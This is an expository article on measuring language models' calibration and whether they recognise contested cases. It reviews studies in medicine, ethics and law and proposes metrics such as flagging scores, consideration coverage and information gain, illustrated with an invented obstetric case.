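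Token probabilities avoid the repetition, but they are less informative for models that reason before answering. By the time such a model writes its answer, its reasoning has usually reached a conclusion, so the answer token has a probability near 1 even if the earlier text contained doubts. Many companies also do not provide these probabilities. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026) tested 19 language models in September 2026 for *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science*, and none of the services returned usable probabilities.

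Models' stated confidence had a reputation for being unreliable. In *Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions*, Omar (2025) gave 12 models 655 medical licensing questions, each in three wordings, and asked for a percentage confidence in every option. Average confidence was 76.1% when the models were right and 74.4% when they were wrong. For GPT-4o, the figures were 64.4% and 59.0%. The largest gap in the results table was 5.9 points, for Llama-3-70B, although the abstract gives a maximum of 5.4.

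GPT-4o was underconfident overall, averaging 63% confidence and 74% accuracy, and its confidence barely differed between right and wrong answers. The models in that study are now old. Its questions had official answers, so it did not test confidence on contested cases.

Some newer models state their confidence much more accurately. Ibrahim and Zaki used 18 text-labelling tasks, such as recognising persuasion, humour and misinformation, and added a line to each prompt asking the model for its confidence from 0 to 100. Across the 15 main tasks, the median calibration error was 0.066 for Claude Opus 5, 0.073 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 0.333 for GPT-5.6 Luna. They also tested Jev, a commercial "decision model" that returns a probability for each label instead of text. Its error was 0.157, which was lower than for 16 of the 19 language models but higher than for three Claude models.

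Part of the Claude models' advantage came from how the researchers formed the bins. Language models tend to state a few round numbers, so the error can depend on where the bin boundaries fall. With bins that held equal numbers of answers, Claude Sonnet 5's error rose from 0.075 to 0.156, while Opus 5's rose only to 0.089.

Calibration was good on most tasks, but not all. One task was to judge how far a reply in an online support conversation explored the other person's feelings. Jev gave 78% of these items a confidence of at least 0.9, but only 38% of those answers matched the label, about the same as its accuracy on the whole task. Opus 5's calibration error on this task was 0.514.

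### Confidence and disagreement in language models

Ibrahim and Zaki compared model confidence with human disagreement on a task in which five people had rated the politeness of each of 498 written requests on a scale from 1 to 25. For each of six models, the researchers correlated confidence with the standard deviation of the five ratings. A negative correlation would mean that the model was less confident where people disagreed more.

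| Model | Correlation of confidence with the spread of ratings |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | +0.14 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +0.10 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | +0.09 |
| Gemma 4 31B | +0.07 |
| Jev | +0.07 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | +0.03 |

All six were positive, though only the first two were statistically significant. Opus 5, which had the lowest calibration error across the tasks, was slightly more confident where the raters disagreed more. Changing the elicitation method did not help either, because the probabilities Jev returned did no better than stated confidence.

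However, the spread of ratings is an imperfect measure of disagreement about the label. Ratings of 17, 19, 21, 23 and 25 are widely spread, but all five people consider the request polite. Ratings of 12, 13, 13, 14 and 14 are close together but fall on both sides of the middle of the scale, so a model should have low confidence in its label for that request. If strongly polite requests tend to get more widely spread ratings, a model with appropriate confidence could produce the positive correlations in the table. Counting how many raters put each request in each category would be a better test.

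*Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) found a similar pattern when it compared 12 models with a panel of physicians on clinical decisions that depend on values. The median entropy of the physicians' decisions was 0.855, equivalent to a split of about 72 to 28. The researchers asked each model about each case ten times at a temperature of 1. Eleven of the 12 models had a median entropy of zero, meaning that each made the same recommendation all ten times in at least half the cases. The researchers found no evidence that a model's recommendations varied more on the cases that divided the physicians.

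Ten identical answers do not prove that a model is certain. A model with a 7% chance of choosing the other option each time would still give ten identical answers in about half of such trials. The comparison also mixes two kinds of variation, since the physicians' entropy measures disagreement among doctors, while repeated answers measure how consistent one model is with itself. A cardiologist asked ten times might also give the same recommendation each time, and could add that many colleagues would decide otherwise. A consistent recommendation is a fault only if the model presents it as what nearly all doctors would do, or if its answers are supposed to reproduce the range of expert opinion, as some researchers propose.

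A developer can ask the model what percentage of cardiologists would prescribe a drug, then score its reply against a panel's votes. This avoids asking how confident the model is that the drug is right, a question with no clear answer when doctors weigh the same facts differently.

### A contrary finding from educational scoring

In *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026), three small models scored educational assessments and stated their confidence in each decision. Their confidence was lower where people disagreed.

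| Model | Confidence when human raters agreed | When they split | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku | 90.9% | 83.3% | 1.16 |
| GPT Nano | 82.4% | 76.9% | 0.69 |
| Gemini Lite | 99.4% | 98.0% | 0.53 |

If confidence is roughly normally distributed, then given one decision that raters agreed on and one that split them, Claude Haiku would be more confident on the agreed decision about 79% of the time. For Gemini Lite the figure would be 65%. Haiku's confidence could help a school choose which scores to check by hand. However, on the split decisions its confidence was too high to predict agreement with the raters, because when two raters give different scores, no score can match more than one of them.

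This result may differ from the others because the experts disagreed for a different reason. Raters who apply a scoring guide probably split mostly on borderline answers, and a model can detect that an answer only partly meets the requirements. A model may also be able to detect missing information, which Borgohain and Mariathas linked to disagreement among physicians. When doctors disagree because they value safety and independence differently, the text may contain no sign of it, and a model would need information about how doctors' values vary.

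### Disagreement or an unfamiliar appearance

A model may be less confident on contested cases only because they are less typical and look unfamiliar. Lower confidence on these cases therefore does not prove that the model's confidence follows expert disagreement. Suppose a model is 95% confident on every typical case and 70% confident on every atypical one, whether or not experts disagree. Its average confidence will still be lower on contested cases if a larger share of them are atypical.

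| | Typical cases | Atypical cases | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 agreed cases | 80 | 20 | 90% |
| 100 contested cases | 40 | 60 | 80% |

The model is ten points less confident on contested cases than on agreed ones, a larger drop than Claude Haiku's. Comparing only typical cases would show that expert disagreement doesn't lower its confidence there, because it is 95% confident on both agreed and contested ones. A researcher with continuous measures of typicality and disagreement can instead predict confidence from typicality and panel entropy together, and check whether entropy still matters among equally typical cases.

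Neither the vision study nor the politeness comparison included typicality ratings, so typicality could partly explain their correlations. That would make the evidence that models recognise disagreement even weaker. Typicality could also hide a real response to disagreement if the contested cases in a set happened to be the most typical.

### Expert disagreement, lay disagreement and error

Most of the people who labelled the photographs and faces had no relevant expertise, which hardly matters for cats and dogs but matters a great deal in medicine. Fifty people without medical training might split over a mole that every dermatologist would recognise as harmless, and a model would be right to be confident about it. They might also agree that a man who falls every month should not take a blood thinner, when cardiologists are divided. Matching a medical model's confidence to lay votes would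 make it too uncertain about the mole and too confident about the blood thinner.

A split among experts can have several causes. The experts may hold firm but differing views, they may each be undecided, or some may have misread the case. The votes look the same whatever the cause, but asking the same experts again a few weeks later helps to tell the causes apart.

Let p_i be the probability that expert i answers A when asked, and p̄ the average over all experts. The total variation in their answers then has two parts:

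p̄(1 − p̄) = Var(p_i) + average of p_i(1 − p_i)

Var(p_i), the variance of the experts' probabilities, measures stable disagreement between them. The second part measures inconsistency within each expert. An expert changes their answer with probability 2p_i(1 − p_i), so the second part is half the share of answers that change between the two rounds. The table applies this to cases that split six to four, where the total is 0.24.

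| Answers that change | Inconsistency | Stable disagreement | Stable share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.24 | 100% |
| 10% | 0.05 | 0.19 | 79% |
| 24% | 0.12 | 0.12 | 50% |
| 48% | 0.24 | 0 | 0% |

This calculation assumes that the experts do not remember their first answers. Remembering them would make the experts look more consistent than they are. Ten experts and one case are also too few to estimate the share of answers that change, so a researcher would pool many similar cases. The pathologists often changed their own diagnoses of borderline breast biopsies, which suggests that the share can be large.

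Repeat ratings cannot separate a slip from indecision, because both can make an expert's answer change, but the experts' reasons can help. An expert who first wrote "no kidney disease" about a patient whose record mentions it misread the case, while one who found the risks evenly balanced both times was undecided. Before measuring a model's confidence, a developer should remove votes based on a misreading from the target but keep those that reflect indecision.

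An expert's firmly held mistake is harder to detect, because the expert will give the same wrong answer in both rounds and the calculation will count it as stable disagreement. Only evidence from outside the panel, such as a biopsy or the patient's later course, can show that the answer was wrong.

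## Recognising a borderline case and stating the competing considerations

A user can tell from a low confidence figure that a case is close, but not why. A good cardiologist asked about the frail man of 88 would say that the decision is close, weigh his risk of stroke against his risk of bleeding, and perhaps ask why he falls. A model might do any one of these without the others, so each needs its own measure.

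### Three abilities and their measures

Flagging means saying that a case is borderline when it is, and not saying so when it isn't. To measure it, a tester needs both contested and clear cases, sorted by a panel's votes:

flagging score = share of contested cases flagged − share of clear cases flagged

Suppose a test has 40 contested and 60 clear cases, and a model's score is the share of contested cases it flags minus the share of clear cases it flags. A model that flags 30 of the contested cases and 6 of the clear ones scores 0.75 − 0.10 = 0.65. A model that hedges on every case scores 1 − 1 = 0, the same as a model that never hedges. Its warnings are useless to users because they appear on every case. A test with only contested cases would not reveal this problem, because the model would be right to flag every one.

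The panelists list the competing considerations on each side and give each one a weight. Coverage is the weight of the considerations the model names, divided by the total weight. The tester should calculate it separately for each side, since a model may give every argument for its own recommendation and few against it. Long answers tend to cover more, so the tester also needs a length limit or a penalty for irrelevant points.

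The last ability is identifying a further fact that would settle the case. A tester can check a proposed fact F by adding each of its possible values f to the case and asking fresh panels:

gain(F) = H(votes before) − Σ_f P(f) × H(votes when F = f)

H is the entropy of the votes, and P(f) is the probability of each value f. A fact that would unite the panel has a gain close to the original entropy, and one that would leave it as divided as before has a gain of zero. If the experts disagree because they hold different values, there may be no deciding fact, and a good answer would include that point. The "seek more information" option in mARC-QA tests only whether a model detects that information is missing.

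Research on ambiguous language developed similar measures. *We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced a dataset of 1,645 examples, annotated by linguists, in which an ambiguity affects whether one sentence follows from another. For instance, only one reading of "I saw the man with the telescope" implies that the man had a telescope. In a result now mainly of historical interest, crowd workers accepted 32% of GPT-4's attempts to spell out the different meanings, compared with 90% of those in the dataset.

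*Aligning Language Models to Explicitly Handle Ambiguity* (2024) describes a scoring rule that requires a model to answer clear questions and ask for clarification of ambiguous ones, so a model that always hedges fails. The method also compares a model's entropy on a question before and after a clarification, and treats a large difference as a sign of ambiguity. This comparison resembles the gain formula, but it measures what is ambiguous to the model rather than to experts.

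### Differential diagnosis in 21 models

In medicine, naming the competing possibilities is called differential diagnosis. In *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, published in *JAMA Network Open* in April, Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026) tested 21 models on 29 cases from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work. Each case moved from possible diagnoses to tests, then to a final diagnosis and treatment. This is the study in which HealthDay reported poor differential diagnosis.

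According to Mass General Brigham's press release *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities*, all the models reached the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time but failed to produce an appropriate differential diagnosis more than 80% of the time.

These two figures use different scales. The questions asked for every option that applied, and medical students matched each response to the answer key. The failure rate counts a response as a failure unless it included every correct option and no incorrect ones, so a model that names five of six possible diagnoses fails just like one that names none. The accuracy figures evidently give partial credit. Peter Attia MD's *Clinical Performance of AI Models* reports both measures for both tasks.

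| | Differential diagnosis | Final diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, with partial credit | About 75% | About 85–95% |
| Failure rate, without partial credit | Over 80% | Under 40% |

The press release compares the top right figure with the bottom left one, which suggests a gap of more than 70 points. One of the researchers made the same comparison between the failure rate on one task and performance on the other in an interview with Medical Economics. When both tasks are given partial credit, Rao and colleagues' regression puts the gap at about 21 points.

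Even comparing only failure rates may exaggerate the difference, because a question with more options gives a model more chances to make a mistake. Suppose a model judges each option correctly 85% of the time, independently of the others. It would get every option right on 20% of ten-option questions (0.85¹⁰) and 61% of three-option questions (0.85³). Its failure rates would be 80% and 39%, although it judges every option equally well. The numbers of options are invented, and the partial-credit gap suggests that the models really were worse at differential diagnosis, but this is a moderate weakness rather than a near-total failure.

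Rao and colleagues conclude that models settle on a single answer too early. The failure rate cannot show this, because a model also fails if it lists too many diagnoses. In the Medical Economics interview, the researcher worried that a stroke patient could wait an extra hour while the model works through diagnoses that should not be on the list. Counting missing and unnecessary diagnoses separately would show which error is more common.

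The study also introduced a composite score meant to penalise uneven performance. It plots accuracy in the five domains as the corners of a pentagon and divides the area by that of a perfect pentagon:

score = (r₁r₂ + r₂r₃ + r₃r₄ + r₄r₅ + r₅r₁)/5

Here r₁ to r₅ are the accuracies. If all five equal r, the score is r², so a balanced model with 85% accuracy scores 72%. Overall accuracy ranged from 81% to 90%, and squaring those figures gives 66% to 81%. The reported scores ranged from 64% to 78%, so most of the apparent loss comes from squaring rather than from imbalance.

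The researchers left optional reasoning settings off and did not test physicians, who might also struggle to match a fixed list exactly. The cases are public, so some models may have seen them in training.

### Five clinical scenarios scored by rubric

A rubric scores each point separately, so it can show which considerations a model omits. In *A Rubric-Based Controlled Comparison of Frontier Language Models*, Ismail, Chen and Merali (2026) had clinicians write five difficult scenarios with ideal answers, and split those answers into 184 criteria weighted from 1 (trivial) to 5 (critical). Claude Opus 4.7 earned 47% of the weighted points on average, GPT 5.4 38% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 37%.

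These averages are low partly because the researchers kept only scenarios on which the same three models averaged below 60%. Their main finding is that the models performed worse on higher clinical priorities than on lower ones.

| Weight | Number of criteria | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT 5.4 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 80% | 80% | 90% |
| 2 | 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 44 | 27% | 34% | 45% |
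| 4 | 21 | 24% | 38% | 38% |
| 5 | 108 | 32% | 32% | 42% |

The inversion depends on the 11 criteria in the top two rows. These are probably mostly about format, since the models met 88% of the criteria for following instructions and 100% of those for style. From weight 3 upwards, success does not fall consistently as importance rises. The models were much better at formatting an answer than at getting its clinical content right, but the results don't show that they missed critical clinical points more often than minor ones.

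All three models missed 55 of the 108 critical criteria. One scenario, about a woman with severe asthma, twins and pre-eclampsia (dangerously high blood pressure in pregnancy), accounts for 33 of them. In the other four scenarios, all three models missed 22 of 70, or 31%. Some of these omissions are serious. In one scenario, every model kept to the admission diagnosis of heart failure even though a blood marker of heart strain had fallen from 1,240 to 680, which counted against continuing fluid overload.

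In the pre-eclampsia scenario, the central question was whether to give a patient with asthma labetalol, which lowers blood pressure but can narrow the airways. The models said her asthma ruled it out. To meet the rubric, they had to call asthma a relative contraindication, meaning a reason against the drug that a strong enough benefit can outweigh. Ismail and colleagues cite a study in which 18.5% of women with both conditions received intravenous labetalol during their hospital stay for delivery. This supports their view that doctors weigh the risks, although most of these women did not receive the drug that way. The rubric reflects one clinician's ideal answer and a colleague's review, and members of a panel might have disagreed on the question.

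Language model graders agreed with the experts' marks on 93% to 95% of criteria. Marking every criterion as unmet would have produced 62% agreement. The experts reconsidered any mark that differed from those of at least two graders, which would raise the agreement if the researchers calculated it after those changes.

### Moral dilemmas scored by rubric

*MoReBench* (2025) applies the same approach to 1,000 moral dilemmas, with 23,018 criteria written by 53 people trained or experienced in moral philosophy. Each criterion has a weight, from −3 for something that would seriously harm an answer to +3 for something essential. The score rises when an answer meets a positive criterion or avoids a negative one. Because longer answers meet more criteria, the researchers also report the score multiplied by 1,000 and divided by the average answer length in characters.

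The rubric separates identifying considerations from integrating them, which means explaining how they interact and making trade-offs. In the reasoning traces of 14 models, the average success rate was 53% for identifying and 48% for integrating. (The paper's text gives 41.5% for integrating, but the individual results average 47.9%.) The two tasks seem about equally hard for these models, all of which date from 2025.

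The researchers also asked experts to write good analyses supporting opposite conclusions in 30 dilemmas. The two sets averaged 0.53 and 0.55 out of 1, so the rubrics did not favour either verdict, which is essential for contested cases. These middling scores suggest that even a good analysis omits many of the points in a long rubric.

Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, argue that this comparison is unfair to models because the philosophers listed what an analysis should contain, while the models wrote one. When Zhu and Lazar asked three leading models to write the list instead, the lists captured 84% to 89% of the philosophers' considerations, compared with scores of 68% to 72% for the same models' ordinary answers. A tester who wants to measure which considerations a model can name should therefore ask for them directly, and check separately whether the model mentions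 them unprompted.

### Two audits of medical ethics recommendations

In *Human-Machine Agreement in Medical Ethics*, Mugu, Carr and colleagues (2025) wrote 44 yes-or-no cases about patients' right to decide for themselves. They compared three models' answers with the majority answer of five physicians, then revised the prompts.

| | Agreement before revision | Agreement after revision |
|---|---|---|
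| ChatGPT (GPT-4o) | 27 of 44 | 39 of 44 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 26 of 44 | 40 of 44 |
| Gemini 1.5 | 22 of 44 | 38 of 44 |

The improvement is hard to interpret because the team revised the prompts on the same 44 cases until the number of disagreements stopped falling. One revision also supplied the missing consideration. In that case, a teacher has brought a nine-year-old girl with a broken elbow to hospital, and she needs surgery that isn't urgent. When asked whether the surgeon could proceed, Gemini answered yes because the operation was in the girl's interest. The revised question asked whether the surgeon had "the necessary consent and authority", and Gemini then answered no because her parents had to agree. It could apply the rule about consent once the question mentioned it, but had not recognised that the case depended on consent.

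Mitsuyama, Watanabe and colleagues (2026), in *Variation in Medical Ethics Recommendations Across Large Language Models*, gave five models 60 dilemmas without defining correct answers. Pairs of models agreed 79% of the time overall, 75% on cases the researchers had rated easy and 80% on those rated hard. If hard cases divided the models as they divide a profession, the models should have agreed less on them. But only eight cases were rated hard, and the ratings were based on the judgment of three researchers, none of them a trained ethicist, rather than on measured disagreement.

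The required format had no option for calling a case borderline, so a model could only lower its stated confidence. Median confidence ranged from 0.75 to 0.95. The scenarios had a median length of 18 words, too short to include most of what an ethics committee would discuss.

The models also sometimes gave the same answer for different reasons. The researchers compared the explanations for seven cases in which all five models had answered no, and found materially different justifications in two. Models that agree on a verdict therefore may not agree on the considerations behind it.

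### Hart's core and penumbra

*Closing the Loop* (2026) recounts H. L. A. Hart's argument that a legal rule has a core of settled meaning surrounded by a "penumbra of doubt", where borderline cases fall. His example is a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule plainly covers a car, but it is unclear whether it covers a bicycle, a toy car or a tank on a war memorial. A lawyer can apply the rule directly to cases in the core, but Hart held that a judge has to exercise discretion in the penumbra.

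In law, flagging a borderline case means recognising that it lies in the penumbra of a rule, where it is unclear whether the rule applies. For a memorial tank in a park that bans vehicles, the considerations would include what "vehicle" usually means and what the ban is for, such as safety or quiet. As with the defendant whose competence is borderline, there may be no further fact about the tank that settles the matter.

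Ronald Dworkin rejected Hart's account and held that judges should look for the interpretation that best justifies the law as a whole, which can favour one answer even in a hard case. On Hart's view, a model should say that the rule leaves the matter open, while on Dworkin's it should argue for the best answer. A tester can avoid taking sides by comparing which cases the model flags as borderline with how lawyers disagree about them, and scoring the model's argument separately.

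Earlier decisions complicate the task. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) cites Cass Sunstein's argument that the main problem in reasoning from cases is working out which similarities and differences are decisive. Suppose a court has banned mopeds from the park and allowed prams. A bicycle is fast like a moped but, like a pram, has no engine. Whether the court should allow it depends on why it banned mopeds, for their speed or for their engines.

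Few tests in law seem to measure whether a model can recognise a borderline case and state the competing considerations. Marino and colleagues' test of compliance with the EU AI Act, for example, gives a model no credit for recognising that the experts disagree.

### Changing one consideration

A model's response can include a consideration that has no influence on its answer. If the response is that the bicycle may enter because it has no engine, a tester can add an electric motor and ask again. If the answer is still yes, but the stated reason is now that bicycles are quiet, the lack of an engine was probably not the basis for the first answer.

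For a fuller check, the tester changes each stated consideration separately, keeping the rest of the case the same. Fresh experts answer each version, and the tester compares how far the model's recommendation and the panel's each move. As with decoy pairs, the tester also needs a version with an irrelevant change, such as the colour of the bicycle. According to Zhu and Lazar, Shaw and colleagues found that incidental emotional details shifted models' moral judgments by more than 30%, even when the dilemma was fairly clear. Mitsuyama and colleagues propose pairs of ethics cases that differ in one sensitive attribute, which would test for the same fault.

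A consideration may have influenced a verdict even if removing it leaves the verdict unchanged. For example, if a patient has two good reasons to refuse a drug, removing one should not change the recommendation. The tester can remove both reasons together, or measure the strength of the recommendation as well as its direction.

### Lists of pros and cons as a learned form

Essays, exam answers and committee reports often set out arguments on both sides, so a model could learn to list such arguments without weighing them. Zhu and Lazar's results give some support to this possibility. Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model, produced lists that captured 81% of the philosophers' considerations, compared with 89% for Claude Opus 4.6. The gap was larger in ordinary answers (54% against 71%).

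Zhu and Lazar take this to mean that small models have much of the relevant moral knowledge. Alternatively, many of the considerations, such as honesty or the interests of everyone affected, may apply to almost any dilemma. Scoring each list against the rubric for a different dilemma would help decide between these explanations. If a list about rationing medicine also covered most of the rubric for a dilemma about chess tutors, a high score would be little evidence that the model understood either case.

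The models' lists contained over twice as many unique points as the philosophers' lists, but many of these concerned the form of a good analysis. About 45% of the points found only in the models' lists were about practical wisdom or framing, compared with 21% of those found only in the philosophers' lists. For consequences, harms and benefits, the shares were 15% for the models and 36% for the philosophers. A language model assigned these labels, so the percentages are approximate. Zhu and Lazar accept that some of the models' extra points may not count as moral considerations.

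No single result would answer the objection, but it would be much weaker if a model flagged contested cases but not clear ones, named considerations specific to each case, and changed its verdict about as much as experts do when one of those considerations changed. The cases would have to be new and unlike well-known dilemmas, since a model could otherwise reproduce a published discussion. Even then, as Zhu and Lazar note about their own results, philosophers could ask whether the model reaches its judgments for the right kind of reasons. Medical students can also memorise and recite four principles of ethics without applying them well, so the same checks would be useful for them.

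### A borderline case, scored

This case, the votes and the model results are invented, but the dilemma comes from Ismail and colleagues' scenario. A woman who is 34 weeks pregnant has pre-eclampsia and a blood pressure of 172/112. One standard drug has not worked, and doctors stopped another because it made her heart race. She has mild asthma. Her record shows that she once took propranolol, which is related to labetalol, for migraine, but not how she tolerated it. Should she receive labetalol?

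The model's response describes this as a close decision. It states that the patient's blood pressure could cause a stroke, that the other drugs have failed and that her asthma is mild, but that labetalol can narrow the airways. It recommends labetalol and adds that a breathing test would help.

Ten obstetricians split six to four in favour. Their reasons supply the list of considerations.

| Consideration | Side | Weight | Did the model name it? |
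|---|---|---|---|
| Her blood pressure could cause a stroke | For | 3 | Yes |
| The other drugs have failed | For | 2 | Yes |
| Her asthma is mild | For | 2 | Yes |
| Labetalol can narrow the airways | Against | 3 | Yes |
| An asthma attack could also deprive the baby of oxygen | Against | 2 | No |
| The effect of a dose lasts for hours | Against | 1 | No |

The model's answer covers 10 of the panel's 13 considerations (77%). It includes all 7 in favour of the drug, which it recommends, but only 3 of the 6 against, so a doctor who relied on the answer would see a weaker case against the drug than the panel did.

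To score how well a model flags borderline cases and weighs the competing considerations, the tester changes one fact at a time, asks a new panel of ten about each version, and runs the model 20 times.

| Version | Doctors in favour | Model runs in favour | Does the model call it close? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 6 of 10 | 14 of 20 | Yes |
| Blood pressure 150/95 | 1 of 10 | 13 of 20 | Yes |
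| Intensive care for asthma last year | 1 of 10 | 4 of 20 | No |
| No asthma | 10 of 10 | 19 of 20 | Yes |

The model flags the contested version but also two of the three clear ones, so its flagging score is 1 − 0.67 = 0.33. It would have received full marks for flagging if it had been scored on the original case alone.

Severe asthma lowers support for the drug by 50 percentage points among both the doctors and the model's runs, so the model weights it about right. Removing the asthma raises support by 40 points among the doctors and 25 among the runs. Lowering the blood pressure reduces the doctors' support by 50 points but the model's by only five, even though blood pressure appeared among the model's reasons for the drug. The average error across the three changes is 20 points. In practice, a tester would average such shifts over many cases.

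The tester also checks the proposed breathing test. Suppose the result has a 0.8 probability of being normal, which would leave the doctors split seven to three, and a 0.2 probability of being poor, which would turn nine of ten against the drug. The gain is 0.97 − (0.8 × 0.88 + 0.2 × 0.47) = 0.17. The obstetricians wanted to know how the patient had tolerated propranolol. If she had no trouble with it, which has a probability of about 0.67, nine of ten would give labetalol, and if it had made her wheeze, none would. The gain from asking is 0.97 − (0.67 × 0.47 + 0.33 × 0) = 0.66, nearly four times as large. The propranolol was in her record, but the model did not ask about it.
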